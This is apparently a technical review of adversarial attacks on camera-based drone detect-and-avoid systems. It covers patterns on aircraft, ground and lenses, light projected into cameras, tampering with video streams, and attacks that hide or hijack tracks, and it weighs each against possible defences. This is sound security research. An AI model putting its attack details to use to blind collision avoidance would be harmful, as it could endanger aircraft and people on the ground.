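| Du and colleagues, car roof | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 3.9 × 2.7 px | 180 m |

A coarse pattern might work with fewer than fifteen pixels, which is not a proven minimum. But at 70 m/s, the fastest closing speed in the AOT encounters, two aircraft close a 250 m gap in less than four seconds, and the ownship should have started to turn well before then. The pattern could still matter if it made the system lose track of an aircraft it had already found.

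### Another flying object

An attacker could mount a pattern on a second drone and fly it in front of the ownship. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) studied this attack in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, using a network that lets a palm-sized drone follow a person. The network estimates the person's position from a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels, and the drone moves to keep the person in view. An attacker could steer the drone by changing this estimate.

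Hanfeld and colleagues optimised the pattern and its position in the image together, so that one patch could produce different false positions depending on where the attacking drone placed it. With two target positions, joint optimisation worked clearly better than optimising a patch for random placements. The attack remained effective for up to four target positions, but the results became less consistent as the number of positions increased.

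The team had the network's weights and tested the patch only digitally, by pasting it into existing photographs, and left a flight test for later. Most of the false positions put the person 1 m in front of the drone, and the farthest was 2 m away.

Detect-and-avoid works at hundreds of times that distance. A panel half a metre wide would cover less than two pixels at 700 m, and it would have to come within about 76 m of the ownship to cover 15 pixels. A drone carrying the panel that close would be well inside the 152 m horizontal limit for an NMAC. ViSafe is designed to avoid other drones, so it might turn away from this one even if the panel had no pattern.

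The two networks also have different tasks. The person-following network outputs a position for every image, so an attacker only has to shift that position, whereas AirTrack first has to detect whether an aircraft is present.

Hiding a third aircraft would be even harder, because the pattern would have to suppress a detection elsewhere in the image. Adhikari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a patch did this against YOLOv3, but their own patch beside an aircraft had a modest effect. In AirTrack, the pattern would also have to appear in the same 512-pixel crop as the third aircraft to affect the second detector directly.

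The need for close range is less of an obstacle when the victim is designed to follow its target. Flaherty reports in *Adversarial umbrella UAV attack* that *FlyTrap* (2025) used a patterned umbrella to draw target-following drones dangerously close, in tests that included three commercial models.

An attacker using a plain decoy, such as a balloon or a small drone near the ownship, needs no pattern or knowledge of the network and would need little more than a rough idea of the ownship's route. The system would be right to report an object but might mistake it for an aircraft farther away.

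### The ground below

A pattern on the ground can be much larger than one on an aircraft, and the attacker does not risk being in a collision. A property owner who objects to drones could put one on a roof or in a field, and someone who wants to disrupt deliveries could put one along a delivery route. Regular routes would make it easier to choose a location.

The camera's view limits how large a pattern on the ground appears and for how long. If a camera with a 48° vertical view points level from 120 m up, it cannot see ground closer than about 270 m ahead. A 10 m square would look about 85 pixels wide and 36 high at that distance, but only 33 by 6 at 700 m, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. A drone flying at 60 knots would close from 700 m to 270 m in about 14 seconds. A pattern off to one side could stay in a side camera's view for longer.

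A pattern on the ground would be a poor way to hide an aircraft. An intruder at the same height as the ownship appears near the horizon, so a nearby ground pattern could appear behind it in the image only if the intruder were flying lower than the ownship. Even then, the intruder's background would keep changing as the two aircraft moved.

Du and colleagues placed strips around cars, which made the attack much easier because the strips stayed right beside the target. Outdoors, the strips still worked less well than roof patches, although they had worked better in the digital test on the same street. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in position, changes of viewpoint and partial obstruction disrupt the spatial relationship between the strips and the car. A pattern far below a moving aircraft would have no stable spatial relationship with it.

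A ground pattern seems better suited to creating a false aircraft or disturbing frame alignment, which relies mostly on ground detail. Neither has been shown for detect-and-avoid. Van Etten leaves a related question for future work, which is whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a network detect a full car park. AirTrack might reject a false aircraft on the ground because the pattern would move with its surroundings in the image, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test AirTrack against deliberate patterns.

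### The lens and the light that reaches it

All the light that forms the image passes through the lens, so an attacker can alter the image by marking the lens or shining light into it, without touching the intruder. The size of the effect in the image does not depend on the intruder's distance, so a mark covers the same pixels whether the aircraft is 300 m or 3 km away.

#### Marks on the lens

*Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) tested a mostly transparent camera sticker with small dots on image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture but do not locate it. In video from a real camera, the sticker made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer about half the time and reduced its accuracy to 27%.

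A dot on a lens sticker is far out of focus, so it appears in the image as a faint, blurred spot. An attacker therefore cannot produce the fine detail that most digital attacks rely on. The sticker also adds the same spots to every image, which makes it a universal perturbation.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to object detectors. They used YOLOv5's weights to design a patch to hide stop signs from it while leaving other objects detectable. Their abstract reports that the patch prevented the detection of 42.27% of stop signs, while detection of other classes remained at nearly 80%. The introduction gives 42.27% as the fall in average precision, which is a different measure, but in either case the detector still found many of the signs.

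In a separate demonstration, they covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with plain coloured film. Under one colour, the car's driver-assistance system missed a stop sign, and under another it read a red traffic light as green. The result has little bearing on AirTrack because a coloured film would mainly darken a greyscale camera's image.

An attacker may not need the detector's weights. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues (2024) designed a lens patch using only a traffic-sign detector's output labels and confidence scores. They report that it was more robust than earlier lens attacks, but it still requires access to the lens.

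The effect of a lens mark on a distant aircraft can be estimated from the formula that Li and colleagues and Zolfi and colleagues both use:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × γ

Here α is the share of the original light that the mark replaces, and γ is the mark's colour. A blurred mark changes little over the width of a tiny aircraft, so it adds almost the same amount to the aircraft and to the sky beside it. The contrast between them is multiplied by 1 − α. If α is 0.25, a helicopter that differed from the sky by 40 grey levels now differs by 30, whatever its range. In the toy model, detection range varies with the square root of contrast, so it would fall from 700 m to about 606 m.

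A mark on the lens would affect the image of a distant aircraft much like a small patch of haze. The effect is worse for an intruder on a collision course, which hardly moves across the image and so may stay behind the mark throughout its approach. A dead insect or a smear of dirt would have the same effect, and routine cleaning would remove both accidental and deliberate marks.

A deliberate mark may also look accidental. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes lens attacks that imitate raindrops, which someone inspecting the aircraft might not recognise as tampering.

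An attacker with access to the lens could cover it, but the system might detect the black image and report a fault. A subtle mark is more likely to cause a failure that the system doesn't report. Zolfi and colleagues had to keep other objects detectable so that their attack would not be obvious. An attack on a detect-and-avoid system is easier to hide, because the system normally detects no aircraft, so missing one produces the same output as an empty sky.

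Using several cameras makes the attack harder. If AirTrack's six cameras are evenly spaced, neighbouring views overlap by almost 24°, and only about the middle 9° of an inner camera's view is not covered by another camera. An attacker would have to mark several lenses to degrade detection over a wide area, unless the system let one camera's poor view override another's good one.

#### Light from outside

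An attacker can shine light into a camera without touching the aircraft. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used a projector to exploit lens flare. When bright light enters a lens, some of it reflects between the glass elements and forms faint shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the image. The projected pictures appeared inside these ghosts, and in one example they made YOLOv3 detect a stop sign that was not there.

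The attack's success rate reached 100% at short distances but fell sharply as the projector moved farther from the camera. The ghost contains less detail at longer range. With the team's best lens, the ghost could hold about 32 by 32 projector pixels at 1 m. By their formula, the number of pixels along each side is inversely proportional to distance, which leaves about 3 by 3 at 10 m and a single spot beyond about 32 m.

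The attack therefore depends on the range from the projector to the ownship, not the range to the intruder. Long range would rule out projecting a detailed traffic sign, but it offers less protection to a detector of distant aircraft, because those aircraft appear as little more than spots. No one has tested whether AirTrack would detect a projected spot as an aircraft.

The attacker would also have to keep the light on a moving target. Man and colleagues assume that the attacker can track the camera and aim at it, and the ghost moves through the image as the angle between attacker and camera changes. The attacker needs a similar camera to study in advance, and the strongest version of the attack requires the classifier's weights.

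Comparing the views from overlapping cameras could also expose a ghost. A real aircraft should appear in the same direction from both cameras, but a ghost's position depends on each lens and its angle to the light. The sun also creates ghosts, and ASTM already lists direct sunlight as a source of interference. Testing in direct sunlight might therefore reveal some of the same weaknesses.

Dazzling the camera requires no pattern. Man and colleagues regard it as easier to detect than their own attack. A system that detects that its camera is blinded can at least warn the operator or land, which it can't do if it accepts a false image as real.

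### The image stream inside the ownship

An attacker who can alter the video between the camera and the detector can change every pixel in every frame. Du et al. and Hanfeld et al. point out that ordinary digital attacks depend on this access. TNO assumed it in a 2024 test in which a faint pattern over the whole frame hid distant vehicles.

The attacker might gain access through a compromised supplier, a maintenance worker or a malicious software update. Possible motives include sabotage by a competitor or a hostile state, and extortion of a company with a large fleet. The attacker does not need to be near the aircraft during the flight, and one compromised update could affect many aircraft at once.

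An attacker with this much control often doesn't need an optimised perturbation. Someone who can rewrite the video could replace the intruder with sky, and someone who can also reach the rest of the onboard computer could delete the detection or send false commands to the autopilot. These attacks don't depend on any weakness in the neural network, so making the detector more robust would not stop them.

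An attacker who controlled only the video link could still benefit from a universal perturbation, because they would not need to find the intruder first or compute a new pattern during the flight. The recorded video might also look normal to an accident investigator. However, the perturbation would have to remain effective after AirTrack's frame alignment and work on more than one network, which nobody has demonstrated.

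The defence is mainly ordinary computer security. If the camera cryptographically signed each frame, the detector could reject frames altered on the way. Signing would not protect against a painted aircraft or a marked lens, because the camera would sign the resulting image as genuine.

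## Do sky, cloud and ground backgrounds help or hinder an attack?

An attacker can hide a real intruder more easily against ground clutter, and can probably create a false one more easily against clear sky. Broken cloud may fall between the two, but no published test of a detect-and-avoid detector seems to report it separately. An attacker outside the ownship can rarely change any of these backgrounds. In the experiments where an altered background did the most damage, researchers either laid a printed pattern directly around a model aircraft or edited the image file.

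### What clutter costs without an attacker

Ghosh and colleagues report AirTrack's results with and without its false-alarm classifier, separately for aircraft above the horizon (80% of the AOT targets) and below it (19%).

| | Above horizon | Below horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, classifier off | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Recall, classifier on | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| False detections per 1,000 images, classifier off | 12.2 | 17.5 |
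| False detections per 1,000 images, classifier on | 1.2 | 2.6 |

AirTrack found about 40% fewer of the aircraft below the horizon than above it, and still produced more false detections there. Clutter may not be the only cause, because the comparison does not match the two groups for range and the network had about four times as many training examples above the horizon as below it.

James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, measured the distance in metres at which an aircraft below the horizon was detected. They filmed a light aircraft with a 10 m wingspan from a Cessna 172 flying towards it at least 60 m higher. A network labelled each pixel of a single greyscale frame as aircraft or background. The system reported an aircraft only after finding it near the same place in a set number of successive frames.

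When the system required 31 frames, or about two seconds of video, it gave no false alarms in ten head-on encounters and detected the aircraft below the horizon at 1,560 m on average. An earlier network that looked above the horizon had a reported range of 2,527 m, also without false alarms. The range below the horizon is 38% shorter, but the two figures come from different systems and flights.

A camera like AirTrack's, 120 m above flat ground, would show an intruder at the same height about 14 pixels above the horizon. If both aircraft fly level, only an intruder in this narrow band can hit the ownship, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report results separately for targets on the horizon.

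### Why a detector uses the pixels around an aircraft

The receptive field of a network's output is the set of input pixels that can affect it. A filter three pixels wide has a receptive field of three pixels. Each further layer widens the field:

new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring values in the layer below. It doubles whenever the network halves the resolution. Three rounds of a three-pixel filter followed by two-pixel pooling, which halves the resolution, give a receptive field 22 pixels wide. If an aircraft fills a 6-by-6-pixel square in the middle of this field, 93% of the pixels that can affect the output are background. Deeper networks can have receptive fields hundreds of pixels wide, although pixels near the centre usually have more influence.

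A detector of tiny objects needs the surrounding pixels to help it tell whether a dark blob is an aircraft, a bird or the gap between two trees. Ghosh and colleagues wanted AirTrack's detectors to learn enough context to ignore false positives. But an attacker might be able to use the same background pixels to make a detector reject a real aircraft.

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed on everyday photographs that a patch can impair detection of objects it doesn't touch. They pasted a patch covering less than 6% of the image into the top-left corner, and used only images in which it touched no object of the targeted class. Patches optimised for individual images reduced YOLOv2's mAP from 76.0 to 55.4. White patches and random noise in the same corner did not reduce it.

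This attack mainly made the detector give objects the wrong class, which is less relevant to AirTrack, which distinguishes aircraft from background. A version that instead suppressed objectness scores still reduced mAP to 58.5, but the team allowed it eight times as many optimisation steps.

Saha and colleagues also made one universal patch for each class and tested three ways of reducing the detector's reliance on context. They attacked each version separately.

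| Detector | All classes, clean | All classes, attacked | Aeroplanes, clean | Aeroplanes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 79.3 | 29.7 |
| Smaller receptive field | 59.6 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Penalty for using pixels outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 | 76.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated photographs | 65.7 | 60.4 | 79.9 | 70.8 |

Shrinking the receptive field removed the attack's effect but made the detector much worse on clean images. Training on pasted objects looks more promising for detect-and-avoid, because it protected aeroplanes without lowering their score on clean images. But the aeroplane figures come from only 68 test photographs, and the aeroplanes probably looked much larger than a distant intruder would. The attacker also needed control of the image file.

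### Patterns printed around an aircraft

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack in a physical scene. They optimised patterns to surround an aircraft without covering it, printed them, placed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale on the prints, and photographed them from above. The table gives the average confidence of five of the 20 detectors they tested, counting any detection with confidence below 0.2 as zero. The attacker had each detector's weights. The patches on and beside the aircraft come from an earlier attack.

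| Detector | No pattern | Patch beside aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Pattern all around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.929 | 0.246 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.503 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.022 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.774 | 0.851 | 0.014 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.847 | 0.701 | 0.438 |

Ten of the 20 detectors failed to detect any of the 18 aircraft. A pattern made for YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model Lian and colleagues used, also hid every aircraft from seven detectors whose weights were not used to make it. Patches from the earlier attack had little effect even at the same size and position as the new ones, so the pattern itself mattered.

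The patterns' position also mattered. In a digital test with the new patterns beside aircraft instead of around them, YOLOv3 kept 75% of its original average precision and Swin Transformer kept 60%. A shorter paper on the attack, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), explains that the team chose the surrounding area after mapping which pixels influenced the detectors. The maps highlighted the area around each aircraft as well as the aircraft itself.

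Detectors that coped best with bad weather were not the best at resisting attacks that use background patterns. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked detectors on overhead images. YOLOv5 came first in six of seven tests of natural noise and weather, including fog, rain and snow, but neither it nor YOLOv3 was among the five detectors most robust to background patterns.

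An attacker could put such a pattern around an aircraft parked on an apron, but an aircraft in flight would fly away from it. The nearest airborne equivalent might be a towed banner, but it would be beside the aircraft, where patches worked poorly.

Ground below the flight path is also a poor place for an attack pattern. AirTrack's second detector works on 512-pixel squares, so a square centred on an intruder includes at most about 256 pixels below it. If the ownship flies level at 120 m and the intruder is at the same height, the nearest ground in that square is about 1.1 km ahead. A 10 m by 10 m pattern on the ground there would cover roughly 21 by 2 pixels.

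### Optimised clouds and fog

Several teams have replaced the usual pixel noise with artificial weather. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts with Perlin noise, a standard way of drawing clouds in computer graphics. This method lays a grid over the image, gives each grid point a random slope and blends smoothly between the points. The attack sums six such layers, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before. It repeatedly adjusts the resulting fog using the network's gradient, then blends it into the image with the same formula that describes a mark on a lens.

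The attacked networks classify a whole overhead photograph by scene type. The fog produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 97.67% and 99.93% of cases on two datasets, and it transferred to other networks in up to 83.74% of cases. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fog's broad, smooth shapes, which also survived image compression and filtering better than pixel noise did.

The attack in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the network's weights. A program describes each cloud with a short list of numbers that control its shape and thickness. It submits cloudy versions of an image to the classifier, reads the returned probabilities, and combines the more successful clouds into new ones.

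*Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2023) applies a related attack to networks that mark the most conspicuous object in an overhead image. The attack changes both the cloud and the exposure of each pixel. Ma and colleagues object that the resulting clouds cover the entire image and contain unnatural noise.

All three attacks require control of the image file, because nobody can shape a real cloud this precisely. The results for whole-image classifiers are also weak evidence of how the attacks would affect detection of a distant aircraft. Like a blurred mark on the lens, smooth fog would mainly reduce a tiny aircraft's contrast with the sky. It might also affect detection by changing the surrounding pixels, but none of these tests measured that.

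Real broken cloud could still help an attacker who chooses where to fly. A white aircraft loses contrast against a white cloud, and small pieces of cloud can resemble aircraft. The same cloud might make a dark aircraft easier to see, so the attacker would need to know how the intruder looks from the ownship.

### Does clear sky leave an attacker nowhere to hide a pattern?

A fine digital pattern stands out against clear sky. Suppose camera noise varies by about 2 grey levels from pixel to pixel, and a perturbation moves each pixel up or down by 8. The variation roughly quadruples, to about 8.2 levels. Over terrain that already varies by 30 levels, the same pattern raises the variation only to 31. A simple check for unusual texture could detect the pattern against the sky but miss it over the terrain.

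This protects an aircraft only if its system includes such a check, and neither AirTrack nor ViSafe describes one. A smooth pattern like Zhuang and colleagues' fog would also add far less variation between neighbouring pixels. A learned check can fail too. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognised 98% of their patched images, but it recognised only 6% when they optimised new patches to fool both the network and the detector. The new patches reduced the detector's mAP almost as much as the old ones.

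Clear sky also weakens defences that use context, because a single aircraft in an empty sky gives them little to compare. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a check on whether each detected object fits its surroundings and the other objects in the scene. The check generally worked better when the scene contained more objects and the detector proposed more regions to compare.

*ADC* (2021) reports that this defence scored above 0.95 against various attacks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the paper then introduces attacks designed to evade the defence.

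An attacker trying to create a false aircraft may not need to hide anything, because clear sky has no clutter that would make a small dark spot look like something else.

### Do false alarms from clutter force a system to miss real aircraft?

Raising the detection threshold to suppress false alarms also shortens the detection range. In the toy model, raising the threshold by 20% cuts the range from 700 m to about 640 m, which is too short for any of the five drones that Ghosh and colleagues considered.

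This trade-off does not explain AirTrack's poor recall against the ground, because Ghosh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and did not raise it for clutter. Their classifier also removed 85% of false detections below the horizon, but only about 5% of correct ones.

Waiting for more frames can reduce false alarms, but it also delays the alarm for a real aircraft. James and colleagues' system gave 48 false alarms an hour when it required 16 frames and none when it required 31. At 15 frames a second, the extra frames take one second, during which two aircraft closing at 70 m/s come 70 m closer.

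An attacker could make this trade-off worse by causing false alarms along a regular route until the operator raised the threshold. The operator could limit the damage by raising the threshold only below the horizon, where the system already performs worst, or by retraining the classifier on the new false alarms.

### Disturbing the ground that AirTrack uses for alignment

When the camera is level, about 80% of the crop that AirTrack uses to align frames lies below the horizon. The alignment network estimates a displacement for each of the crop's 2,560 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels.

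Ghosh and colleagues created three-quarters of the training pairs by shifting and distorting a single frame. They took the rest from successive video frames and calculated the correct movement with a conventional method. The network therefore learned mostly from scenes in which everything moves together.

Natural ground can violate this assumption or provide too little texture. Calm water and fresh snow have few features to match, while waves and traffic move independently of the ground. Repeating patterns can also be ambiguous. Rows of trees 5 m apart would be about 42 pixels apart in the image at 270 m. In a turn of 21 degrees per second, the view shifts by about 84 pixels, or two rows, between frames, so the trees could appear not to have moved. More distant rows look closer together, which gives the network some evidence of the true movement.

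AirTrack discards displacements with low confidence, so a deliberate pattern would have to produce wrong displacements with high confidence. A 10 m square at 270 m covers only about three blocks, too few to outweigh the rest directly, though it might affect neighbouring blocks through their receptive fields. Saha and colleagues cite *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) as evidence that adversarial patches can disrupt networks that estimate image movement, but nobody appears to have tested such a patch on AirTrack's alignment.

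Poor alignment would probably do the most harm below the horizon, where every misaligned road and field boundary would look like a moving object. Clear sky looks much the same after any shift, so an aircraft against it would still stand out, although its apparent movement would be wrong.

The system built by James and colleagues avoids this weakness because its network examines one frame at a time and it does not stabilise the images. Instead, it searches for the aircraft within a 10-by-10-pixel region in the next frame. With a camera like AirTrack's running at 15 frames a second, if the ownship turned at 21 degrees per second, the other aircraft would shift about 56 pixels between frames. That is well outside the search region, so the system would lose a real aircraft even without an attack.

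## Does fooling the detector in some frames also fool the tracker?

Scattered errors in single frames usually don't fool a tracker. It links detections over many frames, so it can ignore an occasional false alarm and keep a track going through an occasional miss. It gives much less protection against a perturbation that works in frame after frame, or one that moves a detection instead of removing it. Researchers have shown this on systems that follow cars or pedestrians. Any conclusion about AirTrack is an inference from its design.

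### How a track starts and ends

A typical tracker starts a tentative track from a new detection and confirms it only after more detections appear near the object's predicted position. If the object then goes undetected, the tracker estimates its position from its past motion, which engineers call coasting. If the object stays undetected for too long, the tracker drops the track.

For video at 30 frames a second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a recommended setting in which the tracker creates a track after six frames of steady detection (0.2 s) and deletes it after 60 frames without a detection (2 s). Ghosh and colleagues describe no confirmation step or deletion rule for AirTrack, which starts a new track as soon as a detection fails to match an existing one. A system that acts on AirTrack's output could add its own rules.

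A more forgiving rule confirms a track when the detector finds the object in at least three of five frames. If the detector finds it in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Detection rate per frame | Chance of confirmation in five frames |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 |

The confirmation rule makes a good detector more reliable but a bad one less so, so an attack that cuts the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.3 removes two-thirds of the detections but more than four-fifths of the confirmations.

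Rules that require more successive detections are easier to disrupt. The below-horizon system that James and colleagues tested needed detections in 31 successive frames to avoid false alarms. If one miss resets the count, a detector that finds the aircraft in 95% of frames completes a given run of 31 about 20% of the time. An attacker could then keep the system from reporting the aircraft by hiding it in one frame out of every 31.

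An established track is much harder to remove. At ten frames a second, a two-second deletion rule requires 20 misses in a row. If each frame independently has a 0.3 chance of detection, the chance of missing any particular 20 frames is less than one in a thousand. A vanishing attack is therefore most likely to succeed before the ownship confirms the intruder, when there is no track to coast.

### When the errors repeat

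The calculation above assumes that each frame is an independent chance to find the aircraft. A fixed perturbation breaks that assumption because the perturbation and most of the scene stay the same from frame to frame. An intruder on a collision course hardly moves across the image, so a pattern that hides it in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

Two attacks that both reduce the average detection rate to 0.3 can affect the tracker very differently. In the first, the detector has an independent 30% chance of finding the aircraft in each frame. In the second, the pattern hides the aircraft in every frame of 70% of encounters, and the detector finds it in every frame of the other 30%.

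| Type of error | Confirmed within five frames | Confirmed within 10 s, at ten frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 0.16 | At least 0.97 |
| All or nothing in each encounter | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, they only delay confirmation of the track, because the detector gets many more chances. If an attack fools the detector in either every frame or none, waiting doesn't help. A real attack would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since a pattern may stop working as the intruder grows larger in the image or the background changes.

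Repetition helps a fabrication attack in the same way. If random noise creates a false detection at a given spot in 1% of frames, the noise passes the three-of-five rule about once in 100,000 tries. A pattern that creates a false detection there in 90% of frames passes the rule 99% of the time.

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used simulated driving video to test whether four conventional trackers filter out a persistent attack. All four follow detections from a separate network. The attack raised the detector's confidence and shrank its boxes, which produced many small false detections. It updated the perturbation once per frame for 300 frames.

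The trackers did not filter out the detector's errors. With the YOLOv3 detector, their scores fell from 53–56 to 15–17 on HOTA, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a tracker detects objects and keeps their identities consistent. With YOLOv4, they fell to 25–27. In the worst case, there were almost nine errors for every real object. The attack did little harm in the first few frames because the perturbation had not yet produced many false detections.

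A single universal perturbation was less effective. YOLOv3 labelled most of the resulting false detections as birds, and YOLOv4 labelled most of them as chairs, so a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard them. AirTrack's false-alarm classifier might discard similar errors, unless the attacker had optimised the pattern against the classifier too.

### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker can do more damage by moving a detection than by removing it. Their target combined YOLOv3 with a standard tracker, which uses a Kalman filter to predict where each object will be and matches it to the detected box that overlaps the prediction. The attack, called tracker hijacking, has three steps:

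1. In one frame, the attacker removes the real car's box and creates a similar one, shifted slightly in a chosen direction.
2. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker accepts it. The Kalman filter interprets the shift as a change in the car's velocity.
3. The attack stops, but the track keeps drifting. If it drifts far enough, the real car's box no longer overlaps the prediction, and the car needs a new track.

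With the recommended settings, the false track can last 2 s, and the real car is missing from the tracker's output for 0.2 s.

The team tested this on 20 driving clips chosen by hand from a random sample of 100. They tried to move a parked car's track into the road in half the clips, and to move the track of a car ahead off the road in the rest. Changing one frame worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on a Kalman filter setting, and changing three consecutive frames worked almost every time. Just hiding the car worked in at most about 25% of cases unless the car stayed hidden until the tracker deleted its track.

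These figures count only frames in which the detector made exactly the intended error. They do not show how often a real patch could cause that error, because the team altered recorded video. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a patch would have to remove one box and create another at the same time.

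Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in more than 98% of frames, a figure that comes from dividing 59 by 60. If frames were independent, even this rate would hide an object for 60 frames in a row only about 36% of the time. With a fixed pattern, long runs of success could be much more common.

A later comparison found almost no advantage for hijacking over hiding. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested both on pedestrian videos, along with its own attack, which swaps the tracks of two people. The table shows how often a person lost their original track after the attacker altered up to 20 frames.

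| Tracker and scene | Hiding the person | Hijacking | Swapping tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT, ordinary street scenes | 83% | 79% | 91% |
| ByteTrack, ordinary street scenes | 70% | 68% | 91% |
| FairMOT, dense crowds | 84% | 84% | 96% |
| ByteTrack, dense crowds | 62% | 59% | 95% |

Hiding probably worked better here than on cars because the team attacked only people who overlapped someone else. When the detector misses one person, the tracker can attach their track to a neighbour. A lone aircraft has no neighbour, so the car results are the better guide to hiding an intruder that the ownship is already tracking.

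### Other ways to break a track

Wang and colleagues confused trackers without altering any images. In their attack, AdvTraj, a person or vehicle speeds up or slows down near another, so that the tracker's straight-line prediction lands on the wrong object. The tracker then assigns the attacker's identity to the target. In simulation, the attack always worked against SORT, a simple tracker whose method the attacker knew, and up to 93% of the time against five others. When people performed simpler manoeuvres in the real world, they succeeded up to 45% of the time.

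Some newer trackers describe each object's appearance and motion with a list of numbers, called a query. The network passes each query to the next frame and updates it there, so it needs no separate matching step. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents two attacks on such trackers. Query flooding creates persistent false tracks that use up the limited number of queries and displace real tracks. Memory corruption makes an object's current query as different as possible from its previous one, which breaks the link between frames.

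In the digital tests, the team applied each perturbation to a single frame with ε = 8/255. The table gives HOTA scores on ordinary street scenes. Daedalus is an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes.

| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | Daedalus | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
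| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

Both new attacks beat hijacking on every tracker except MOTR, where all the attacks did about equally well. But Daedalus matched or nearly matched the better new attack on three of the five trackers. The new attacks had a clear advantage on Samba, and on MeMOTR in dense crowds, where memory corruption cut HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7 and Daedalus cut it only to 62.5.

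Altering one frame can disrupt tracking in later frames. In one example, query flooding in frame 10 made MeMOTR drop every track, and the tracker did not start new ones until frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that ordinary trackers match detections anew in each frame, which limits how far an error can spread.

These attacks need detailed knowledge of the tracker. In a test that altered three frames, flooding designed for MeMOTR cut its HOTA from 67 to 29, but attacks designed for the other trackers only lowered MeMOTR's score to 55–61. Lightly blurring the images before tracking restored about 60% of what MeMOTR had lost to memory corruption, though an attacker who knew about the blurring could try to allow for it. The team also simulated attacks that shake a camera's stabiliser with sound or disturb its electronics with radio interference,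 but did not test them on a working system.

### Does offset matching protect AirTrack?

AirTrack's offset matching avoids comparing overlap, which is unreliable for tiny boxes. If a 6-pixel box moves sideways by 3 pixels, its overlap with its original position falls to one-third of their combined area. A 100-pixel box would have to move 50 pixels to lose as much. Offset matching instead links a detection to a track if

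‖(pₜ + d) − pₜ₋₁‖ < κ

where pₜ is the detection's current position, d is the predicted displacement back to the previous frame, pₜ₋₁ is the track's previous position, and κ is a distance threshold.

AirTrack's tracking works well without an attacker. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, it changed an aircraft's track identity 0.0009 times per image, compared with 0.0872 for YOLOv5 with SORT, which matches detections by overlap. Part of the difference may come from the detectors. AirTrack's exact rate is uncertain because the separate rates reported for aircraft above and below the horizon (0.0073 and 0.0011) are both higher than its overall rate, but all three are far below SORT's.

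However, offset matching gives an attacker another output to manipulate. Suppose the track was at horizontal position 1,000 in the previous frame. A perturbation could create a false detection at 1,008 with a displacement of −8, which points back to exactly 1,000, so the tracker would accept the match. Overlap matching requires the false box to stay close to a prediction based on earlier frames, whereas in offset matching the attacked network produces both the detection and the displacement used to match it.

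The shift in this example is only one cell of AirTrack's heatmap, but at ten frames a second it looks like movement of 80 pixels a second, or about 2° a second in a camera like AirTrack's. This exceeds the maximum angular-rate error of 0.9° a second that Ghosh and colleagues work with. The Kalman filter would absorb some of the jump, but an intruder on a collision course could briefly appear to be crossing safely.

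AirTrack should recover more easily than the tracker that Jia and colleagues attacked, because it does not use the Kalman filter's velocity to match detections. When the real detection returns, it either rejoins the track or starts a new one immediately. But AirTrack also uses each image as the previous image when it processes the next frame, so one altered image could affect two outputs.

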